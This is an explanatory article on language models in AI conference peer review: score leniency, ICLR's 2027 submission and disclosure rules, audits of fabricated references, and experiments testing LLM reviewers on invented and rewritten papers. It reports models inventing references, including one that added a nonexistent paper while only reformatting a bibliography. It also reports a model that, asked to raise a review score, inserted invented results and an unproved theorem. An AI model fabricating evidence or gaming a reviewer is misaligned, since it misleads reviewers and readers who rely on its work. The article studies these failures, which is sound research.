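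Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each ICLR paper as a rough measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. Scores in LLM-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human reviews for the weakest papers, and about the same for good papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

They then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one LLM-assisted review and one human review. LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than human reviews did, and human-written papers 0.24 points higher. The difference between these gaps was about 0.10, down from 0.38 before, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the researchers split the papers by quality, no group showed a significant difference.

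I think general leniency explains most of the original gap, but the study can't rule out a modest preference for machine prose. The four quality groups contained between 29 and 173 LLM-assisted papers, which may be too few to detect a small effect. A separate regression found about half a point of extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers of middling quality, where a small change in score can decide acceptance. That analysis compared different papers, so it's weaker evidence than the paired comparison, and one reviewer's opinion is a noisy measure of quality. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's result points in the same direction, since AI-generated reviews there also rated heavily AI-generated papers higher than human-written reviews of the same papers did.

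Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, review several hundred ICLR 2025 papers to see how a model reviews without a human to moderate it. It scored nearly all of them between 6 and 7. If a reviewer gives every paper 6.5, their score will be 2.5 points above other reviewers' on a paper those reviewers rate 4, but only half a point above on a paper they rate 6. Uniform scores therefore look like a preference for whichever group of papers people rate lower, and GPT-4o did appear to favour LLM-assisted papers by 0.63 points. The gap vanished among accepted papers. Uniform scores are also nearly useless for choosing which papers to accept. Human reviewers who used LLMs distinguished stronger papers from weaker ones better than GPT-4o did alone, so many of them must have contributed some judgement of their own.

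Area chairs also used LLMs, for up to 49% of the metareviews explaining their recommendations at ICLR 2025, by the same measure. Papers with LLM-assisted metareviews were somewhat more likely to be accepted than others with similar scores. The difference would be about five percentage points for a paper with an even chance of acceptance. Area chairs probably weren't leaving these decisions to the models. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, while the area chairs had accepted 107. Area chairs may prefer to write rejections themselves because a rejection needs a more careful argument.

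### Limits on submissions in 2027

For the 2027 conference, ICLR's new program chairs tried to reduce the number of papers before review began. They said that AI systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims in them. They added that even when such a paper is correct, AI still tends to choose poor research questions. They cited a post by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability".

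A person may now be an author of at most 20 submissions. The chairs admitted that they could hardly imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but chose a high limit to protect junior researchers who have little say over which papers their supervisors join. The cap would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors in 2026, none of whom had more than 20 papers accepted. Unlike TMLR's quota, it does not depend on how many coauthors each paper has.

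The limit on newcomers is much tighter. A researcher may join only one submission on which no author is qualified to review. To qualify, an author needs at least one accepted paper at a listed AI conference or journal. ICLR desk-rejects excess papers at random until every author is within the quota, so a team can lose its best paper.

The 2026 results give some support for this rule. Among papers that reached full review, those with no author on the reviewing committee were accepted at about half the rate of the others. Yet the chairs called many papers from this group excellent. They also conceded that the rule penalises established researchers from other disciplines and tempts qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as coauthors. The rule will also penalise some alignment researchers, because workshop papers and Alignment Forum posts do not count as qualifying publications,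 so someone who has worked in the field for years could be a newcomer under ICLR's definition.

Anyone who is an author on three or more papers must also review at least six, as ICLR already required in 2026. If a submission has any qualified authors, at least one of them must register to review at least three papers. Reviewers who don't finish their reviews can have their own papers desk-rejected, which gives them a reason to submit reviews on time but also to let a model write them.

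The new disclosure rules address that risk more directly. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must also file their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior chairs, but not authors, can see these and compare them with the final review. Using AI to write the original, or posting a final review that differs substantially from it, counts as misrepresentation. Honest reviewers can therefore show that the judgement was theirs, which they could not do with a detector's score. A dishonest reviewer can still evade the rules by not disclosing LLM use or by having a model write a convincing set of rough notes to file as the original.

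ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a statement on their use of AI. They must disclose help with hypotheses, methods, proofs and the interpretation of results. The policy only recommends disclosing that a model drafted parts of the paper or edited its code. In 2026 the conference asked for disclosure of any use. Both rules rely on authors to report honestly. The new list gives readers more information about the research and may give them less about who wrote the prose. This seems sensible, since a mistake in a proof matters more than who wrote a paragraph.

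ICLR still publishes author names for every submission after the decisions, and immediately for withdrawn papers. The chairs think this has become more valuable now that papers take so little effort to produce.

### The autumn 2026 round

Submissions nevertheless rose to about 60,000, according to Hiemstra (2026). That is about three times the 2026 figure and, as the AI researcher Denny Zhou noted, more than all previous editions combined. At four reviews per paper, ICLR would need about 240,000 reviews, or about thirteen per reviewer if the pool were the same size as in 2026. The conference has presumably had to recruit many more reviewers in a single year.

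The organisers also offered authors an AI check before the deadline. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) announced free feedback from a system built on Google's Gemini models. Authors could use the feedback to improve their papers, but only they could see it, so reviewers could not use it to find flaws that the authors chose to ignore.

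Some authors seem not to have checked their papers at all. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions with leftover placeholders or statements that some results were provisional or invented. One table carried the note "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Another paper's abstract had a blank in place of the main findings. Shah found the papers with an automated search, then read the matches and removed ambiguous ones. A few of the remaining matches may still be harmless. For example, two mention pending values that Shah could not find in the manuscript.

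Twenty papers are a tiny fraction of the total, and Shah did not examine a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate reliably how common the problem is. Shah cautions that the notes do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. But the notes are better evidence of neglect than a high Pangram score, which a careful author can also get. Shah reported the papers to the organisers. Decisions are due on 9 December 2026, after which ICLR will publish the authors' names whether or not it accepts their work.

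## Fabricated references and citation padding, from NeurIPS 2025 to ACL 2026

A reference to a paper that does not exist is much harder for an author to explain than a Pangram score. An author accused because of a score can reply that a person wrote every word, and the venue may be unable to prove otherwise. ICLR and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop both rejected papers for fabricated references, and several groups of researchers have tried to count them. At least one count was badly wrong, and its author later cut the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

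### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next word. After a sentence about protecting computer code, a likely reference has two common names, a title with the right technical terms, a journal that sounds real and a recent year. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) reports one like this from a NeurIPS 2025 paper, which cited a 2023 article in the *Journal of Software Engineering* called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly by Alex Brown and James Wilson. Xu, Qiu and colleagues could find no such article, but a reviewer skimming forty references would have no reason to check this one.

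Models reproduce famous papers best, probably because their training text cites those papers so often. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% of the references were fabricated, depending on the model. The rate rose with the claimed year of publication, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. The prompts required a fixed number of references, so a model had to produce more even after it had listed every paper it could recall. Authors who ask for one reference at a time may get fewer fabricated ones.

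Web search reduces the problem without removing it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with search tools the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard file format for references. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the errors were omissions, and the models invented 1.8% of the fields. When an ordinary program fetched the official record and the model revised its entry to match, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

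A model can also add errors to a bibliography when asked only to format it. In the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica Hullman describes a friend who asked a model to fix the formatting of a list of correct references just before a deadline. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as a coauthor alongside some renowned researchers.

Some authors pick up false references without using a model. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. At least two real papers cited it. Xu and colleagues traced a wrong title for AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, through 16 papers. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview.

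### How a checker works, and where it fails

Citation-checking software first extracts the references, usually from a PDF. A PDF records where characters sit on a page but not which ones form a title or an author's name, so the software has to infer this. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a common extraction program, sometimes recovered only about 10 of a paper's 50 references because it lost the list at a page break. Lost references go unchecked, and garbled ones can look fabricated.

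The checker then compares each title with databases of real publications. Sakai and colleagues scored the similarity of two titles, s₁ and s₂, as

1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and |s₁| and |s₂| are the titles' lengths. They accepted a score of 0.9 or more, so an 80-character title could differ from the real one by eight characters. That leaves room for typing errors. But the rule flags a real paper if the author has misremembered half the title, and it accepts an invented list of authors if the title is real.

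If the databases have no match, the checker searches the web. This finds blog posts, technical reports and papers too recent for the databases, but it may also find a fabricated reference that other authors have copied. Search services sometimes block automated queries, and a badly designed checker will count a blocked query as evidence that the paper does not exist. Alignment papers are probably more prone than most to false alarms at this stage, because they often cite forum posts and company reports that bibliographic databases leave out.

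Finally, a person checks the references that the software has flagged. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references they collected, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them. They confirmed 739 (29%) as invalid. The rest were 1,301 real papers and 490 websites and other non-academic sources. Even a careful search that fails to find a paper does not prove that it never existed. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the papers they could not trace are internal or restricted documents.

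Xu and colleagues also tried using models in place of people. Each of the 13 models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and on average they got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model scored 56% by calling 94 of the 100 references invalid. The models had web search through a third-party service, which may not have worked as well as the developers' own tools, and current models may do far better.

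Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 flagged papers by hand and found that the number of flags in a paper helps predict whether any of them is correct.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

Organisers who inspected only the papers with four or more flags would read 77 papers instead of 2,950, but they would miss 80% of the affected ones.

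### One hundred references at NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, which sells an AI-text detector and a reference checker, ran the checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some of the references should have been obvious to anyone who looked, such as one by "Firstname Lastname and Others", but others would have fooled a specialist. For example, one paper cited an article called "Transformer circuits" in the journal *Distill*, by Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and other well-known interpretability researchers. Most of them did write a paper together, but with a different title, publisher and year.

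GPTZero's definition covers both distorted references to real papers and complete inventions. It excludes misspellings, dead links and other mistakes a person could plausibly make. One NeurIPS paper credited WebVoyager, a real paper about an AI agent that browses the web, to "John Doe and Jane Smith". A checker that compared only titles would have accepted it. Another team replied that they had made a mistake when generating a reference, and supplied the paper they had meant to cite, which had the same first author but a different title and different co-authors.

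Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most prominent fault. Ansari judged that 66 were completely invented and 27 mixed real and invented details. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had a plausible title that matched no real paper. Another paper's identifier was also a secondary fault in 29 references. A reviewer who clicks on such an identifier reaches a real paper and may not notice that it is the wrong one.

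Ansari classified all the references alone, and the categories overlap. The method gave each reference both a primary and a secondary label, which weakens the article's main claim that every reference combined several kinds of deception. Ansari also suggests that a model learned one false reference from a contaminated preprint and repeated it. But that preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so they may be versions of the same work, and the authors may have copied the entry from the preprint.

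Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. One paper had 13, and the four worst had 28 between them.

A member of GPTZero's staff checked every flagged reference, but the company was also using the analysis to promote its checker, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that ICLR had hired GPTZero to check future submissions, according to GPTZero's chief executive. GPTZero says that the checker catches 99 of every 100 flawed references. It admits that false positives are more common than misses, but gives no figure for them. Its report also doesn't include a count from before ChatGPT, which would show how many of these errors are new.

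### The trend since 2020

Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference, with an average of 0.89%. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, which is about 105 more affected papers than the earlier average would predict. Some of the references counted as invalid are real papers cited under the wrong title. Nearly one paper in a hundred had an invalid reference before language models were in wide use, so a single invalid reference is poor evidence that the author used a model.

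Sakai and colleagues found a much steeper rise at three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Fabricated references appeared in 20 of 7,236 papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 of 10,606 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true figures are probably higher, because the checker covered only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences.

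At EMNLP 2025, "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the subject areas with higher shares of affected papers. Interpretability had a lower share but a fairly large number of papers. The safety area was new that year, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that new topics struggle to attract qualified reviewers. The counts for single areas are small, so a few more or fewer papers could change the order.

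The largest study avoids deciding which individual references are fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to databases of real publications. Some references had always failed to match, because of typing errors, obscure sources or faults in the software. The researchers measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use, and attributed the later excess to fabrication:

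estimated fabrications = (current unmatched rate − earlier unmatched rate) × number of references.

Suppose that 1.0% of references in old papers failed to match and 1.4% in new papers do. A million new references would then include 14,000 unmatched ones, compared with 10,000 at the old rate, and the extra 4,000 or so are probably fabricated. This estimate doesn't require identifying which references are fabricated, and errors that affect old and new papers equally cancel out in the subtraction.

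By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references in these four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to December.

The method depends on ordinary failures staying constant. If authors have begun to cite more blog posts, or if databases have become slower to add new papers, some of the excess is unrelated to language models. But the excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM use, and in individual papers that showed those signs. The estimate could also be too low. The researchers accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so they would have accepted a fabricated title that enough people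 had copied.

Zhao and colleagues found that the excess unmatched references were spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Solo authors, small teams and less experienced researchers had higher rates of unmatched references.

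Existing checks caught few of the fabrications. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not audit reference lists. arXiv has since introduced a one-year ban. Journals also missed most of them. When the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, 85.3% of the fabrications remained.

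### A rate of 17% that fell to 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 recent surveys of research on language models could not be traced. A reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. İlter rechecked the data, found that the result did not hold, and replaced the paper in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) gives the corrected rate as 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

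The original program read references from PDFs and looked up their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers. When a PDF lost the space after a DOI, the program included the next words in the lookup, which failed, and it recorded the DOI as invented. By misreading DOIs, it labelled 154 references as broken links. It had attached extra text to the DOI in 116 of them and cut the DOI short in another 33.

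The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, although İlter had presented the results as covering all 50. Those 16 papers contained a third of the references. İlter could not reproduce the published statistics for individual papers from the archived data. The first version also claimed that the rate had been stable for 16 months, but the papers spanned only four and a half months.

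For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' LaTeX source files, where each entry is separate and its text intact. The new program recorded a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found", and İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references individually. İlter then traced the 939 references that the first version had classified as phantoms.

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
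|---|---|
| Real works that the new program verified | 652 |
| Faulty identifiers, non-academic sources or unchecked entries | 42 |
| References reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| No matching reference, probably fragments of tables and captions | 208 |

The first version had therefore flagged hundreds of real papers as fabricated and missed all 13 fabricated references. Nine of the 13 were in papers whose references it had never read.

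Nine of the fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine details of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cites REPE, a real method for training multilingual systems, but changes the title, authors and conference, and adds an identifier in the conference's format. Two others carry the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort, so a checker that looks up the number will confirm them. Even the new program was poor at identifying the fabrications. Its first pass flagged 49 candidates, of which only 5 were fabricated, and it put the other 8 fabrications in a milder category because their titles resembled real ones.

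İlter was the only person who made the final judgements, with help from Claude, and did not search separately for most of the 326 doubtful references. But the new estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 0.25%, so it would have to be wrong by a very large margin for the old estimate to be right.

The correction casts only limited doubt on the other studies. The programs used by Sakai et al. and Xu et al. also read PDFs, but people checked everything the programs flagged, so extraction errors would mostly have led to missed fabrications. Zhao et al. did not confirm each case, but they subtracted the earlier error rate.

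The low rate of fabrication is a serious problem for a venue that wants to reject papers automatically. Suppose a checker catches 99% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Among 10,000 references, 14 of them fabricated, it would catch all or nearly all of the 14 but also flag about 100 real ones, so about seven out of eight flags would be wrong. An honest author with 40 references would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). İlter still wants submission systems to check references, but wants them to report the evidence and its uncertainty instead of a pass or fail.

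The 13 fabricated references were in 4 of the 50 surveys, so 8% of the surveys were affected, although only 0.14% of the references were fabricated. The two percentages differ so much because surveys have very long reference lists. The share of papers affected is more useful to venues, since they reject whole papers rather than individual references.

### ACL 2026 rejects more than 100 accepted papers

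The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) applied the strictest penalty so far at its annual conference, ACL 2026. During the final checks before publication, the program chairs found over 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work and rejected all of them. According to the ACL statement, an automated system flagged possible problems, and the chairs and senior area chairs then confirmed that the references did not exist. Reviewers had caught other cases earlier. The association's executive later decided that the rejected papers must go through normal resubmission.

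The chairs considered a nonexistent reference a breach of the association's ethics policy whether a person or a model had written it, so they did not try to establish which had and did not need an AI-text detector. They recognised that some authors had probably made travel plans.

Human confirmation protects authors from most of the errors in İlter's first study. But the statement omits how many references the system flagged and how many the chairs cleared. It also sets no threshold for how much a reference can differ from a real paper before it counts as nonexistent, so chairs might disagree about whether a reference with a real title and the wrong authors is a fabrication or a bad mistake. The interpretability workshop's chairs had rejected papers only for egregious cases.

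Sakai and colleagues had argued against this kind of penalty. They wrote that authors can copy a false entry from Google Scholar in good faith, and that reviewers had accepted the papers for their substance. They wanted venues to offer tools for checking references before submission and to encourage corrections afterwards. Their article appeared in the ACL 2026 proceedings, edited by the four chairs who had signed the statement.

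### What one fabricated reference proves

The NeurIPS board took a much milder position than ACL. In a statement that Goldman quotes, it responded to GPTZero's findings by saying that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for the BibTeX entry. The board said that working out the implications would take much more effort.

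Hullman thinks venues should treat a fabricated reference as they would treat fabricated experimental results, even if there is only one and the rest of the paper is sound. Authors cite earlier work partly to support their claims, so an invented source is invented evidence. Authors who let a model handle references without checking them either don't know that models make such errors or don't care enough about the facts, and the first is hard to believe of machine learning researchers. Hullman was less concerned about whether NeurIPS retracted or corrected the 2025 papers than about the board's failure to say it would not tolerate fabricated references in future.

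The board is right that a false reference does not invalidate a proof, and Hullman is right that carelessness will spread if it has no consequences. The comparison with experimental results is less convincing, because papers rely on their references to very different degrees. One of the NeurIPS papers, a study of how language models learn misleading associations from syntax, cited two invented articles, on legal document analysis and financial forecasting. Judging by their titles, these articles supported a passing remark about the uses of language models, and the study would lose little without them. An invented source for a theorem that a paper's proof depends on would be far more damaging.

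A fabricated reference can also be a sign of other faults. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, although the moderators were not auditing bibliographies. A fabricated reference is therefore a good reason to examine a paper more closely. One reader who replied to Hullman suggested, as a compromise, that the venue reject the paper but let the authors correct and resubmit it, with the burden on them to dispel doubts about the rest of the work.

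Another reader thought many researchers regard citations as a formality. In health research, for instance, authors routinely cite a study of how much harm a disease does to establish that the disease is bad.

### Real references that do not help

Citation padding means adding real references that the argument doesn't need or that don't support the sentence they are attached to. Checking that a reference exists cannot detect this. For example, a paper might claim that a training method makes models less deceptive, and cite a real study of the method that never measured deception. The reference will pass the check because its title, authors and identifier all match a real publication.

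Zhao and colleagues say citations that do not support the accompanying claim are more common and harder to detect than citations of nonexistent works, but they did not count the unsupportive ones. The other audits tested only whether the cited works existed, so they give no rate for citation padding in alignment research or any other field.

A survey by Xu and colleagues suggests how padding could get into papers and stay there, but it does not show how often this happens. Of 75 researchers who used AI tools, 13 admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. These were small groups of volunteers describing their own behaviour, and some may have been reluctant to admit to bad habits. An unread paper may also support the claim it is cited for.

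There is better evidence that models favour well-known work. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests for references, the titles that recurred most often were famous, such as U-Net in computer vision. Zhao and colleagues looked at the real references in papers that also contained unmatched ones, assuming that a model had probably suggested some of them. These references went to more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers did. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could not tell which references a model had chosen. A famous paper may be the right one to cite, but an author who accepts a model's suggestions may overlook a less famous paper that is closer to the subject, such as a recent one that contradicts the claim.

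Stricter checks that cited papers exist could encourage padding. Language models cite famous papers most accurately, so an author worried about rejection can safely let a model fill the bibliography with them. None of these studies tested whether authors do this.

To test whether a source supports a claim, a tool has to identify what the sentence asserts, obtain the full text of the cited paper, find the relevant passage and judge whether it says the same thing. This is difficult because many papers are behind paywalls and authors often attach several references to a sentence that makes several claims. Zhao and colleagues point to several attempts, including BibAgent, which looks for miscitations in scientific papers, and FACTUM, which looks for citation errors in long answers that models write from retrieved documents. They consider reliable detection an open problem.

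A commenter on Hullman's post described a simpler precaution for authors who use a model, which is to have it download each paper and quote the passage it relies on, then have a second model check the quotation. A venue could also ask authors for these passages, so that a reviewer could check a doubtful claim in a minute or two. This would help with sources that don't support a claim, but not with sources the argument doesn't need, because judging that requires someone who knows the field. ACL's statement makes authors responsible for confirming that every source they cite exists and is relevant, though the papers it rejected had cited sources that don't exist.

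## Experiments with unsound and restyled papers before LLM reviewers

A paper can cite only real and relevant sources and still describe an experiment that never took place. Conference records cannot show how well language models catch such fabrication, because nobody knows which submissions are sound, and many reviewers mix a model's opinion with their own. Several research teams have therefore run controlled experiments in which they choose a paper's flaws, or how two versions of it differ, and have LLM reviewers score it without human help.

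### Papers about experiments that never happened

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments. The model invented the data, drew figures from them and wrote up the results with references. It used five kinds of misleading presentation, from inflated claims to a proof with a hidden gap, one at a time or all together.

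Three older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers, and the researchers averaged the three scores. To set a cut-off for acceptance, they had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They chose 7 to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. They also tried 6.67, above which a real paper had at least an even chance of being accepted by ICLR.

Depending on the kind of presentation, the models accepted between 32% and 67% of the invented papers at the stricter cut-off and between 49% and 82% at the looser one. The exact percentages mean little, because the cut-offs differ by only a third of a point, the effect of one reviewer adding one point. The comparison with real papers is more informative. At a cut-off meant to pass about a third of real submissions, the models passed at least as large a share of the invented papers, and about twice that share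 with the most successful presentation.

At least one reviewer model raised a concern about the integrity of the work for 31% to 52% of these papers, again depending on the presentation. GPT-5 identified these concerns by reading the reviews, and most of them came from o3. But o3 still gave an acceptance-level score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. With three kinds of presentation, o4-mini gave such a score to every paper it had flagged, though the reported rates imply that it had flagged only two to five papers in each. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper should not get an acceptance-level score unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

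Telling the models to look for fabrication helped little. The researchers mixed 50 invented papers with 50 real submissions and asked the models to judge in each review whether the paper was fabricated. Concerns became more common, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter cut-off. o3 flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones, while the other two models flagged none of the invented papers. The instruction may partly explain these results, because it told the models to look for AI-generated content, which a paper about a real experiment can also contain.

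Using more reviewers would not necessarily help either. Jiang and colleagues show that, for a panel of M reviewers, the probability of a wrong decision is at most

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)),

where γ is the distance between the paper's expected score and the cut-off, σ² is the variance of a single review, and b − a is the range of the scale. The bound shrinks quickly as M grows. But a "wrong" decision here is one that differs from what the same models would decide on average. If their average score for an invented paper is above the cut-off, a larger panel will accept it more reliably. The derivation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models from one company.

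No human reviewers read the invented papers, which is the most serious gap in the experiment. A person who sees only the manuscript can't rerun the work it describes either, and might have accepted many of the papers. The experiment also included no honest papers by GPT-5 about real results, so it is unclear how much of the acceptance rate was due to deception and how much to fluent prose. The results are a good reason not to let these three models accept papers on their own, but they do not show that people would have done better.

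### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Genuine papers can also score higher without any further research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. They then gave each paper and its review to a model with instructions to rewrite the paper for a higher score, which they call "paper laundering". They tried four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across these 24 combinations, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them.

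The researchers intended the changes to be cosmetic, but the instructions also asked the model to address the review's criticisms. They inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the edits were stylistic, but the model had added a section of invented accuracy figures to one paper and a theorem without a proof to another. The 0.45 points therefore reflect invented content as well as style. This is worse for a venue than a pure preference for style, because an LLM reviewer that gives credit for invented results is failing at a more basic task.

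In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated style from content more carefully. They had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. One version imitated the English of native writers, one imitated that of non-native writers, one expressed more confidence, and one expressed less. Every version had to be grammatical and keep the original claims and evidence. Automated checks found little change in meaning, though the less confident versions matched the originals least well.

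Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reviewed the results and consistently favoured the more confident versions. The effect of native or non-native style was much smaller and varied from model to model. LLM reviewers may therefore treat non-native English more fairly than the human readers who marked it down in an earlier experiment.

The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "appears to", per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. Because the confident versions were much closer to the originals, the difference in scores could be mostly a penalty for heavy hedging. Some penalty might be fair, since "this method may reduce deception" is a weaker claim than "this method reduces deception". But alignment researchers often have good reason to hedge, particularly when they draw conclusions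 about future systems from tests on current ones, and marking them down for it encourages them to claim more than they know.

### Simulated rounds of research, review and revision

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated the whole cycle of writing, review and resubmission in *LLM-REVal*. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had two DeepSeek models write 100 more papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 played three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and an area chair. A paper passed if its average score was at least 6. In a preliminary test on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted, this procedure matched the conference's decision 74% of the time.

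| | Average score | Higher score in matched pair | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 5.94 | 26% | 49% |
| LLM-written papers | 6.21 | 66% | 78% |

In the LLM-written papers, the model predicted all the results because running the experiments would have taken too long. The LLM reviewer therefore preferred papers with made-up numbers to papers with measured ones, even though nobody had tried to deceive it. The average scores differed by only 0.28 points, but this had a large effect on acceptance because both averages were close to the cut-off. Li and colleagues found the same preference with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small Gemini 2.5 model as reviewers.

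The researchers suspect that the prose was partly responsible. When a model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers while preserving the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25-point rise is nearly as large as the gap in scores between human-written and LLM-written papers.

To test whether people shared the LLM reviewer's preference, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the biggest lead. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They chose the human-written paper in 17 judgements (56.7%) and the LLM-written one in 10 (33.3%). If the annotators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. They were also likely to disagree with the LLM reviewer to some extent because these pairs were its most extreme. Only seven of the 13 annotators had reviewed papers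 before, and three were co-authors of the study. On the other hand, the annotators saw the papers without figures, references or appendices, which may have made the human-written ones look less complete.

Evidence from real conferences does not show such a strong preference. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers at ICLR received lower scores than others, even from LLM-assisted reviewers, though those papers may have been weaker to begin with.

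In the next stage of the simulation, DeepSeek-V3 revised the rejected papers in response to the LLM reviews. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 LLM-written ones. Part of this rise was probably luck, since papers selected for low scores tend to do better the next time. But human annotators judged that the revisions to the LLM-written papers had made progress on 81 (47%) of the 174 criticisms that a change of text could address.

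This procedure closely resembles paper laundering. In both experiments, a model rewrote the paper after reading an LLM review, and the score rose by about a third to half a point. Li and colleagues present the rise as evidence that LLM feedback can help inexperienced researchers, while Baumann and colleagues present it as gaming. Each interpretation can be right for some edits. Describing a real experiment more clearly improves a paper, but an invented experiment makes it fraudulent if the author leaves it in. Because the score can rise in either case, someone who knows what the researchers did has to check the changes.

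### Papers that report failures

All the LLM-written papers in the simulation passed within two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers still had not passed after five. Li and colleagues noticed that a disproportionate number of the low-scoring human-written papers were about bias, risks, attacks on models or limitations. They counted words associated with these subjects in every abstract. Human-written papers with more of these words tended to score lower. Among LLM-written papers, whose abstracts stayed positive in tone, those with more of these words tended to score higher.

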